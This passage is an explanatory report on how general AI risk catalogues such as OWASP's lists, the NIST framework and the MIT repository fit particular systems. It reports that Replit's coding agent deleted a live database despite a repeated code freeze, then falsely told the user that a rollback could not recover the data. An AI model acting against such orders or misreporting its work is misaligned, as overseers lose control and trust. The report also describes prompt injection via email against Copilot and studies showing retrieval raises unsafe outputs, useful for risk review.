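# How well general AI risk catalogues fit particular AI systems

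## Risk catalogues, reviews and the systems they are applied to

A risk catalogue is a published list of things that can go wrong with AI systems, usually sorted into categories. Companies, public bodies and auditors use these lists when they review a system, to identify its risks and decide what to do about them. Most catalogues describe AI in general, or the standard machine-learning pipeline in which a team gathers data, trains a model and uses its predictions. The system under review is often something else, such as a program that runs commands on a company's servers, an assistant that writes code, or a chatbot that answers from a firm's own documents. Reviewers can start with a shared general list, a list for that type of system, or an analysis of the system itself, and it is not obvious which finds the most problems.

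### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a browser-based programming platform. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote and ran the code. During the project he declared a "code and action freeze" (Fortune, 2025), meaning that nothing in the live system was allowed to change. By SaaStr's account, he repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent still ran commands that deleted the live application's database, which held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

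The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. But he tried the rollback and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025). The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes.

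Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. TechTarget reported that he also acknowledged the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation, which may explain the false statement about the rollback. Lemkin is the only source for the number of warnings and the number of lost records.

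*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline reconstruction of a case in which an agent failed. The agent had been told to change nothing, but its task appeared to require altering the database, and it had credentials for the live one. A failure like this, which happens in ordinary use with no attacker involved, is a no-adversary failure.

The terms risk source, failure and harm help to analyse the case. A risk source is a condition that makes a failure possible. Here, development and the live application shared one database, the agent could delete data from it, and the freeze was written only in the agent's instructions, so nothing in the platform enforced it. A failure is what the system then does wrong, which here was running the commands. The false statement about the rollback was another failure, with its own source. Harm is the resulting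 damage. SaaStr lost its data for a while, and Lemkin lost time and a good deal of trust in the product.

The distinction matters because a fix can remove one of these and leave another in place. Replit's current documentation describes a production database separate from the development one, so later development work no longer modifies live data directly. This removes a risk source, but it does not make an agent obey a freeze, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's other promised change, a planning-only mode, would do so either. The size of the harm was also partly luck, since the same failure would have done far more damage if the rollback had not worked.

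*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) defines harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests", which fits this report's use of the term. However, its term "sociotechnical failure mode" covers both risk sources and failures, because it includes malicious users and social structures as well as software faults.

### How a review uses a catalogue

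A reviewer of a system like Replit's might use the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a catalogue from OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security. Its ten categories for agents include Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse, Identity and Privilege Abuse, Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents. The set of categories a catalogue uses to sort its entries is called its taxonomy. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) separates taxonomies that classify why something went wrong from those that classify the damage. A reviewer who starts from a list of causes, such as "tool misuse", still has to work out the damage, such as "financial loss", and one who starts from a list of damage still has to work out the causes.

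The review usually has three steps. The reviewer picks the entries that seem relevant, judges how likely and how severe each one is, and assigns controls, which are measures that prevent the failure or limit its harm. In its AI Risk Management Framework, which Li and colleagues take as their starting point, the US standards institute NIST also stresses identifying risks and then ranking them by projected impact.

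A reviewer might apply the OWASP list to an agent set up as Replit's was and pick Tool Misuse. To judge likelihood, the reviewer needs to know which commands the agent can run and whether a person sees them first. Severity depends on what those commands can reach and whether a tested backup exists. A sensible control might be a separate database, or credentials that permit reading but not deleting. The catalogue contains none of these details because they belong to the deployment, meaning one AI system in use, with its model, tools, data, permissions, users and surroundings. A catalogue heading may prompt a reviewer to look for a risk, but its usefulness depends a great deal on the kind of system under review.

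### Four kinds of system

A bank's model for scoring loan applications is an example of a standard machine-learning pipeline. The model is trained on a table of past loans. It then takes one application at a time, in fixed fields, and outputs a number. A loan officer, or a rule set by the bank's staff, turns that number into a decision, so the model itself changes nothing. Problems tend to come from how people use the score and from the data, since past loans may reflect old prejudice or new applicants may differ from those in the table. An older taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues describe suits this sort of system well. It sorts incidents by the system's goal, its method and the technical cause of failure, with entries such as face recognition and distributional bias.

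When a user asks a question, an application that answers from retrieved documents searches a store of texts, such as a company's policies or a mailbox, and passes what it finds to a language model along with the question. The model therefore reads text that neither the developer nor the user has checked. This makes prompt injection possible, in which instructions hidden in the text redirect what the model does. Such an attack can work even when the application is meant only to produce an answer and leave the user to decide what to do with it. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send data out during an ordinary session, without the user clicking on the email. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 487 publicly disclosed events, classes this as "demonstrated", meaning that researchers showed a weakness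 could be exploited but no real party was harmed. It uses this class because no source documents harm to a customer.

A coding assistant reads a project's source files, documentation, error messages and test results, and often packages from outside the project. It proposes changes to the code and sometimes commands to run. In the simplest arrangement, a developer reviews each proposal and accepts or rejects it. Kumar and colleagues call a system an approval-gated copilot when consequential actions must pass an explicit confirmation step. This step stops only the flaws that the developer notices. A flawed line that looks right can be approved and cause damage months later, when somebody runs the code.

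Wang and colleagues define an agent as a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and then acts on what they return. One agent may run commands on a server, another may manage someone's mailbox and delete messages, and a third may sign cryptocurrency transfers. Because an agent reads the results of its own actions, one misread result can shape its next command. An agent's credentials determine what it can change. Users often give approval only once, when they hand over the task. Kumar and colleagues code the Replit agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had delegated. Their example of full autonomy is a posting bot that ran in a continuous loop, choosing and publishing text with no person in between.

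A single product can be either a coding assistant or an agent. If a user switches off the confirmation step, the assistant becomes an agent, though its name stays the same. Kumar and colleagues therefore code the authority that the system exercised in the event rather than the product's advertised maximum. Reviewers would benefit from doing the same, since a review based on the product's label may start from the wrong list.

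### Four ways a list can fail to transfer

The simplest way a catalogue can fail to fit a system is by having no category for what goes wrong. When Li and colleagues sorted 499 incidents using categories from earlier literature, they found that none covered magazines closing their submission portals because of the volume of machine-written stories, so they added "overburdening ecosystems". Catalogues also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that if a taxonomy organised by technical method predates the transformer (the design behind today's language models), most incidents would now fall under "other".

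A risk category can be too broad to prompt the right question. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, a public record of the Replit case, carries the label "Lack of capability or robustness". A machine classifier assigned the label from a general taxonomy of seven domains and 24 subdomains, drawn up by researchers at MIT. The label is accurate, but it gives a reviewer little reason to ask before launch whether development sessions and the live site share a database. The obvious remedy is specialisation, rewriting a general catalogue for one type of system or one deployment. The entry might then become "the agent can delete live customer records while it runs tests", which a reviewer can check.

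Sometimes one failure fits several categories. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file the Replit case under Rogue Agents, their entry for misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. But Tool Misuse, from the same list of ten, fits the deletion at least as well. Kumar and colleagues apply that category when an agent "uses a legitimate tool unsafely while remaining within its granted privileges". A reviewer who sees a rogue agent will probably look for a better-behaved model, while one who sees a misused tool will look at the tool. A third may enter the event under both headings and count it as two risks.

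Lastly, some entries do not apply to the system under review. OWASP's entry on insecure communication between agents, for example, concerns spoofed messages that misdirect whole groups of agents, and a deployment with a single agent has no such messages. An entry like this is easy to strike out, but it still takes attention, and a long list with many of them may well lead reviewers to tick quickly past the entries that do apply.

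### Coverage and recall

Two measures separate the quality of a list from the quality of a review that uses it. Coverage is the share of observed failures for which a catalogue has a category:

coverage = (observed failures with a category in the catalogue) ÷ (all observed failures)

Recall is the share of failures that occurred, or that experts know of, which a review had named:

recall = (failures that the review had named) ÷ (all failures that occurred or that experts know of)

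Take an invented company that reviews a coding agent before launch and then counts ten failures in the first year.

| Category in the catalogue | Failures in the first year | Of these, in the review beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 4 | 1 |
| False statements to the user | 3 | 0 |
| Abuse of privileges | 2 | 0 |
| Unexpected code execution | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2 |

All 10 failures fit a category in the list, so coverage is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%. The review had selected Tool Misuse and noted under it that the agent might call a paid service too often, which happened. It had not mentioned the other three Tool Misuse failures, one of which was a deletion through a shared database. Overall, the review had identified only 2 of the 10 failures, so recall is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

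Recall depends heavily on how strictly one counts a failure as named. If the bare heading "tool misuse" counts as naming all four failures beneath it, recall in the example rises to 50%, and a reviewer who copied out every heading would reach 100% without looking at the system. Recall would then measure only coverage. Recall is informative only if "named" means something like "described concretely enough that somebody could have acted on it".

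Recall has two further weaknesses. It does not penalize false alarms, so a review that listed every conceivable mishap would score perfectly but be useless. And if only failures that occurred are counted, a review gets no credit for those it prevents. If the team reads the warning and separates the databases, the deletion never happens and so is not counted. Adding failures that experts know of corrects for this, but makes the measure depend on the experts.

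Kumar and colleagues built a crosswalk, a table that assigns the entries of one list, or a set of incidents, to the categories of another list. It assigns the events in their registry to the OWASP categories, and all 451 events within the scope of the OWASP list received at least one category. They set aside another 36 events, mostly failures of perception and planning in non-generative systems such as vehicles and robots. Counting those, coverage would be 93%. Kumar and colleagues warn that full coverage does not validate the assignments, 175 of which were made by rules alone. A more basic reason for caution is that the people and rules assigning events to categories work from an account of what happened, while a reviewer before launch has no such account and has to anticipate the event from the category.

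### What incident databases record

Both measures need a set of failures to count, which researchers mostly take from incident databases. An incident here is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, events that nearly caused harm, whereas the definition used by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires that harm occurred. A typical record contains little detail. The one for the Replit case has a short description, a date, the alleged developer and victims, five news reports and a few category labels. It has no field for the agent's permissions, which a reviewer would most like to know, and Kumar and colleagues found that general databases do not consistently require such details. Records can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and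 Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered his data.

Failures that never reach an incident database are a bigger problem than details missing from its records. Most entries begin with a news story, a public disclosure or a volunteer's submission, and companies have little incentive to publicise faults they find in their own products. Li and colleagues expect deepfakes to be over-reported because they make good stories, and unsanctioned AI use at work to be under-reported because employees hide it. The databases they used also define an incident as a single event, which excludes slow harms such as a gradual loss of critical thinking among people who rely on a chatbot. Nobody counts the uses that went well, so the number of incidents in a category doesn't give a failure rate. Kumar and colleagues add that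 safeguards that work seldom appear in reports. A coverage figure from such a database therefore measures how well a catalogue fits the failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish, and it can be high even if the catalogue covers none of the others.

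## The case for one shared list

Incident databases record only some of what goes wrong, and a single reviewer will remember even less. A reviewer with a background in software security will think of stolen credentials long before bad medical advice from a chatbot, and a fairness specialist may well do the reverse. If every reviewer works through the same catalogue for every AI system, one person's blind spots matter less.

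There is some evidence that people forget many of the risks of AI when they try to list them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 published documents on the risks of AI and found that the average framework covered 8 of the 24 kinds of risk in the whole collection. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 20. These frameworks came from people who had set out to classify AI risks, so a product team working to a launch date would probably leave out even more.

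A general entry can also lead a reviewer to the right question about a particular system. The 2025 edition of OWASP's general list for applications that use large language models (LLMs) already had an entry called "excessive agency" when the Replit deletion happened that year. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains, the entry covers damaging actions that follow from a model's unexpected or manipulated output, and the main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Although the entry doesn't mention code freezes or shared databases, a reviewer who took it seriously would have asked what Replit's agent could delete.

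A common list also lets organisations compare results. Slattery and colleagues note that "privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two firms that both report a low privacy risk may therefore have assessed different things. With shared definitions, they would at least be assessing the same thing. A common list also makes it possible to compare incidents. The AI Incident Database has labels from the MIT taxonomy for 988 incidents, so anyone can see that 283 of them fall under malicious use and 76 under privacy and security. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how MIT researchers and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, mapped over 1,000 governance documents to common taxonomies, which lets readers look for risks that few of the documents address.

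Regulators and auditors probably have the most to gain, because they see many systems and have to treat the organisations behind them alike. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners a single framework for judging how banks use AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It includes a table that sets an illustrative risk beside each component. With a framework like this, a bank can prepare for an examination, and it can object if an examiner strays from the text. (The OCC writes "Super Intelligence" for AI, in line with a White House order of 29 September 2026 that Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes as a terminology problem for governance programmes. Even the name of the subject can change under a shared vocabulary.)

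The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage and document the systems' risks. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, argue that companies need to share this information with one another and with the authorities, while the systems and the law both keep changing. They built a machine-readable vocabulary for companies to describe how they use a system and the risks of that use. A shared vocabulary is more modest than a common checklist, because companies agree on how to describe a risk but each still has to work out which risks its own system has.

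### How the MIT repository came about

The MIT AI Risk Repository, the source of the taxonomy in the AI Incident Database, combines existing lists of AI risks. In April 2024 Slattery and colleagues searched academic and preprint databases for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. The search, together with references, citations and a first round of expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these by title and abstract, using software that learns from the reviewers' choices to show likely candidates first, and stopped when it no longer turned up anything relevant. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and visitors to the website have since suggested another 122, of which the team accepted 31, bringing the total to 74.

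The team then copied every risk category and subcategory into a database, keeping the original wording where possible. This produced 1,725 entries but fewer separate risks, because the frameworks overlap. For example, if ten frameworks each have a category for biased outputs, the database holds ten entries on biased outputs.

The researchers started with an existing taxonomy, tried to fit a sample of entries into it, and changed the categories where entries did not fit. They repeated these steps until the categories no longer needed changing. They went through the whole process twice, because some sources classified risks by cause and others by the resulting harm.

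The causal taxonomy is based on one that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published in 2016. It gives each risk one value for each of three variables.

| Variable | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | When does the risk occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

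"Other" covers anything mixed or unclear. The Replit deletion would presumably count as caused by AI, unintentional and occurring after deployment. So would a chatbot inventing a court case or a delivery robot driving into a pond.

Slattery and colleagues had enough information to code 1,480 entries this way. They attribute 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and place 62% after deployment and 13% before it. These percentages describe what authors have chosen to write about, and they change as the team adds documents. When the repository launched, the shares were 51% for AI and 34% for humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the split to design interventions, with training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI.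 That seems a mistake, since the number of entries doesn't measure how much harm each group of risks causes.

The domain taxonomy sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. It started from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. Many entries did not fit these areas, especially those on technical failures, security weaknesses and poor governance. The MIT team therefore added a seventh domain, for AI system safety, failures and limitations, as well as subdomains, which now number 24. More than three quarters of the source frameworks deal with system safety in some form, but only 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

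The repository keeps growing. Its first version appeared in August 2024, and by December 2025 it held over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The figures of 1,725 and 74 date from March 2026, and Golpayegani and colleagues still cite them in their paper from that autumn. Regular updates improve coverage but make the repository less of a fixed reference. For example, the AI Incident Database still describes the domain taxonomy as having 23 categories. An organisation that compares its results with last year's, or with someone else's, therefore needs to check which edition each of them used.

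### The NIST framework and its profiles

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is more a procedure than a list. NIST describes it as voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities and applies at every stage. Roughly, map means working out the context and the risks, measure means assessing those risks, and manage means dealing with them. NIST says users can apply these last three to a specific system and a specific stage of its life.

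The user therefore has to tailor the framework to each system. A bank could set up its governance once and then map its loan-scoring model and its customer chatbot separately. It could ask about past loan data when mapping the loan model, and about who can edit the documents the chatbot retrieves. The framework gives the bank a reason to ask such questions, but the bank has to come up with most of them itself.

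NIST does some of the narrowing itself by publishing what it calls profiles. It released a profile for generative AI, AI 600-1, on 26 July 2024. According to the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, this profile can help organisations identify risks peculiar to generative AI, and it proposes actions they can choose from to suit their goals and priorities. "Generative AI" is still a broad class, which includes image generators, coding assistants and chatbots that answer from company documents. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure, so it is now narrowing by sector as well as by technology. Neither kind of profile is specific to a single deployment, with its particular tools and permissions.

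NIST seems well aware of this. In August 2026 it published a draft on testing, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests.

Version 1.0 of the main framework, from January 2023, is still current. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September 2026, still lists it under its original name. But a revision is in progress, and part of the brief came from the White House, whose AI Action Plan of July 2025 tasked NIST with removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Supporters of a common reference value its stability, and the revision is an awkward case for them because a topic can be dropped from an official list for reasons unrelated to how often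 systems fail.

### The OWASP list for LLM applications

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is narrower because it covers only security risks in applications that use a language model. The current edition dates from August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the ten entries, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, shows how their positions changed since the previous edition.

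| Rank in 2026 | Entry | What it concerns | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data that reaches people who should not have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Damaging actions that needless tools, permissions or autonomy make possible | 6 |
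| 4 | Supply chain | Untrustworthy models, data or software from outside | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training data or with the model itself | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up computing costs or block other users | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False output credible enough for a person or a program to act on it | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of instructions and other text that users are not supposed to see | 7, under a narrower name |
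| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index that an application searches to retrieve documents | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software that runs or displays the model's output unchecked | 5 |

For the first time, OWASP's ranking draws on incidents as well as practitioners' votes. The votes carry three quarters of the weight, and the rest comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, says in OWASP's announcement (2026) that the team was "testing that community expertise against thousands of real-world incidents".

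The two sources disagree about prompt injection. Practitioners put it first, but on the incident count alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP explains that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count can't show whether teams are holding off a serious danger or experts are overrating a minor one. Anyone could use the same argument to keep a favourite entry near the top of a list.

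Misinformation has the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap in the list and suggests that practitioners still picture a user who trusts a fluent answer too much. In newer applications, the answer often goes straight into a tool call or code without anyone reading it first. OWASP's voters seem to have underrated misinformation, and NIST has instructions to remove the subject from its framework. OWASP uses the term for a model's own false output, and the White House may well have meant something else, but a reviewer who relied only on the revised framework could still have no reminder to check for false output.

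OWASP now limits the list to models that serve as a component of an application, and it has a separate list for models that act as agents. According to Invicti, OWASP says neither list is complete on its own. An appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including both NIST documents, so a company that has done its review in OWASP's terms can translate the results for an auditor who works in NIST's.

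### What passes from list to list

A catalogue compiled from other catalogues can only be as good as its sources. Li and colleagues complain that much of the literature on AI risks lacks grounding in real incidents and often omits who is affected and how the harm comes about. They also criticise the MIT causal taxonomy, saying that its causes are too coarse and that it gives no information about who tends to suffer each type of harm.

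The makeup of the repository gives the objection some support. Of the 74 documents, 27 do not define what sort of AI they mean. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded any framework that dealt with a single sector or one very specific tool. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it left out the documents most likely to contain the details that a reviewer of a hospital system or a particular image generator needs. They themselves recommend focused taxonomies to users with a narrow domain, such as medical diagnostics.

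A heading such as "false or misleading information" doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to protect the user or other people, and this matters in practice. Li and colleagues found that most of their generative AI incidents harmed people other than the user. They contrast this with an analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which the vast majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand, so the difference may be smaller than it looks. But if it holds even roughly, who needs protecting depends on the type of system.

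The study by Li and colleagues gives some evidence of how large the inherited gaps are. Its final taxonomy, built from two earlier ones, has 41 harms, and only one of them, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from all the earlier work the researchers had reviewed. This suggests that the old lists named harms fairly well, though coders who start from a list tend to find what is on it. The gaps in causes were larger. The taxonomy of failures the researchers started from dealt with engineering faults, but many of the incidents arose from how people used the systems, so the researchers had to write new categories for those. The objection about inherited gaps is therefore much stronger for lists of causes than for lists of harms, and this matters because a reviewer needs the causes to choose a control.

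### Starting points and what people do with them

When critics complain that these lists lack detail about particular systems, their makers can fairly reply that they never offered them as finished reviews. Neil Thompson of MIT, one of the repository's authors, told ITPro, "We are starting with a comprehensive checklist". The plan was to use it to find gaps in what organisations do, such as everyone working on one risk while ignoring another of similar importance. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository doesn't record the likelihood or severity of risks, or how they interact, and that they haven't tested whether outsiders can apply the categories reliably. NIST leaves the mapping to the user.

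The reply is less convincing because Slattery and colleagues also tell developers to use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration before deployment". They add that organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain. A company could do this with 24 short paragraphs without ever looking at its system's permissions, and it would have much less reason to go beyond the list if completing it counted as proof of care.

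*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can go. The study covers model cards, the short documents developers publish to describe their models, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 cards, and 64,116 of them (14%) had a section on risks or limitations. The site's default template includes a request for this information. The paper's counts break down as follows.

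| What the risk section contained | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The default template, not filled in | 52,983 | 83% |
| Nothing substantive for another reason, such as a pointer to another card | 1,465 | 2% |
| Risk content that duplicated another card's | 6,996 | 11% |
| Distinct risk content, counting one card for each text | 2,672 | 4% |

By their count, 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, including the untouched templates. In a 2022 snapshot, 17% of cards had a risk section and about 1% had a unique one. By 2024, the share of all cards with a unique risk section had fallen to 0.6%.

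Model cards are a harsh test because many people on Hugging Face are sharing a model for free, the site has no standard requirements for content, and a card is not a formal risk review. Some of the copying is also defensible. Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers adapt an existing model and reuse its risk section, and the original model's weaknesses often carry over. But the copied text can't cover the developer's changes or the new use. A bank facing an examiner would surely do better, although an examiner who checks only that every box has text in it would not notice a copied answer.

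The template is also a nearly blank form, whereas a risk catalogue has entries already written. These could help by giving a reviewer something to react to, but they could equally make matters worse, because pasting a ready-made entry into a report is easier than filling in an empty box.

Even the original sections varied widely. Some developers wrote that their model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion", which is true of every model on the site. Others warned about texts longer than 128 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or about poor results with particular dialects. Users can act on these specific warnings, which developers can write only after studying the model's behavior.

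## The case for a list written for each type of system

People who favour specialised lists want reviewers to have warnings like "this model fails on texts longer than 128 tokens", which come from studying a particular model. They doubt that a general catalogue can supply them. A reviewer given an entry such as "privacy" still has to know how this kind of system stores data, what it can change and how it tends to break, and few reviewers know all that. Someone who does could rewrite the list once for, say, applications that answer from documents, and everyone who later reviewed such an application would benefit.

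Picking the relevant entries is hard even for specialists. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks against language-model systems and defences against them. They say that so many threats are now known that it is difficult to tell which ones apply to a particular system design. They therefore sorted the threats by six uses of a language model, including chatbots, document retrieval and agents, and by design choices such as where the input comes from and what the model can access.

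A company could also study each system from scratch, without a list. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) accept this as an interim measure for agents but call it "unsustainable in the long run" in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework from a Singapore university and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. A list for each type would at least spread the work over many reviews.

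### The same model with and without documents

The best evidence that the type of system matters comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether eleven models were safer when answering from a trustworthy source than when answering on their own. They collected 5,592 harmful questions, such as requests for instructions to write malware, and sorted them into 16 categories taken from OpenAI's policy. They gave each model every question twice, once alone and once with the five best matches from a search of 20 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. They used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies unsafe text, to evaluate the answers.

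Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers much more often with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. Unsafe content in Wikipedia explains only a little of this increase, since just 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained any unsafe paragraphs. The shares of unsafe answers for six of the models were as follows.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
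|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Unsafe documents made things much worse, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B the overall rate works out as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% ≈ 9.2%

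so more than four fifths of its unsafe answers followed documents with nothing wrong in them. In some of these cases the model put harmless information to a harmful use. It turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others it ignored the instruction to use only the documents and added material from its own training that it would otherwise have withheld. An and colleagues suspect that safety training does not carry over to the task of summarising sources. Gemma seems to be an exception, but it was simply bad at the task. It refused 22% of a set of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer.

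Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in 7 of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. A reviewer who had tested only the model without documents and removed the other nine categories would have been wrong about all nine. However, the general categories still covered every failure, so this result supports repeating the tests on each type of system rather than adding new categories. The tests also had to change, because attack prompts that succeeded against a model without documents failed once it had documents to read. At least one safety benchmark has now been made for retrieval systems, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026).

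The models in the study are old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study also assumes a user who asks harmful questions, which matters little for a chatbot that tells staff how much holiday they have left.

### What general filters miss in finance

The case for new headings is better in finance. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a taxonomy of content risks for investment management and capital markets. It is organised around firms that invest, firms that arrange trades, and the vendors that supply both with technology, because these have different legal duties. In the United States, for example, an investment adviser must serve the client's best interest, while a broker who deals with institutions only has to meet a looser standard of suitability. The same chatbot recommendation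 could therefore be acceptable at one firm and a breach at another.

Some risks are hard to see from outside the industry. Banks hold material non-public information, meaning facts that would move a share price if they were known. An assistant that shows such a fact to the wrong employee may contribute to insider trading, even if the text is polite, accurate and free of personal data.

The researchers, who work at the financial data company Bloomberg, then tested open-source guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The test material came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The filters failed to detect most of the risks in the taxonomy. This is unsurprising, since their developers had built them around general categories such as hate speech and violence, but it shows that risks can go undetected when a category is missing.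 A human reviewer at a bank might think to check for insider trading without being prompted, but a filter won't check for it if its categories leave it out.

Even where a general list has the right heading, its advice may not suit the sector. The safety benchmark of MLCommons, an industry consortium, has a category for specialised advice, and it accepts financial advice if the model adds a disclaimer. Gehrmann and colleagues think this is reasonable for the maker of a general-purpose model but may not satisfy the rules that bind a broker. (Their study and the one on retrieval both came largely from Bloomberg and share an author, so they are not fully independent.)

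### Four operations

Turning a general list into a special one takes four operations, which are dropping, splitting, adding and restating.

Reviewers should drop an entry only if it cannot apply because the system lacks something the failure needs. For example, a review of a single agent can drop the entry on messages between agents. It isn't enough that nobody has seen the failure yet, as the nine quiet categories of Llama-3-8B show.

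Splitting an entry separates cases that need different controls. For example, "excessive agency" covers both an agent with a delete command it never needs and an agent with suitable commands but an account that has far too many permissions. Removing the command fixes the first problem, but the second requires changing the account.

Adding means including failures that the general list lacks, such as the leak of inside information. These have to come from other sources, such as incidents, tests, the law or people who do the work, so adding is the hardest of the four to do at a desk.

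Restating puts each remaining entry in terms of the system's data, tools and permissions. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use outside tools, adapting OWASP's list for LLM applications and other sources into six categories with 16 subcategories. A general entry on sensitive information became, among other things, reading the computer's configuration files and credentials. Other subcategories cover sending emails without authorisation and deleting critical files. An entry as general as "excessive agency" can't be tested as it stands, but with these subcategories the researchers could build 32 test cases and decide each one by looking for physical evidence, such as a changed file or a line in a server's log.

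### A government agency's procedure

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech adapted general risks to its own chatbots. A team first lists the risks relevant to its use of AI, drawing on applicable laws and published sources, including the MIT repository and the NIST framework. It then considers how each risk would appear in practice and whether the organisation could tolerate it. A maker of aerospace parts may care little about hateful content but a great deal about wrong technical details, while the operator of a companion chatbot may have the opposite priorities. Finally, legal, product, technical and compliance staff check the draft list for gaps.

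This procedure starts from the shared lists, so the two camps disagree more about how much to rewrite a list before using it than about where to start.

Goh and colleagues also give three guidelines for keeping the result practical. They recommend concentrating on concrete, present-day harms, anchoring definitions in law where possible, and making a distinction only if it leads to a different mitigation. The last is probably the most valuable, because a team can use it to decide when to stop splitting risks into separate entries.

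GovTech's own list has three categories and twelve subcategories.

| Category | Subcategories | Reason for including it |
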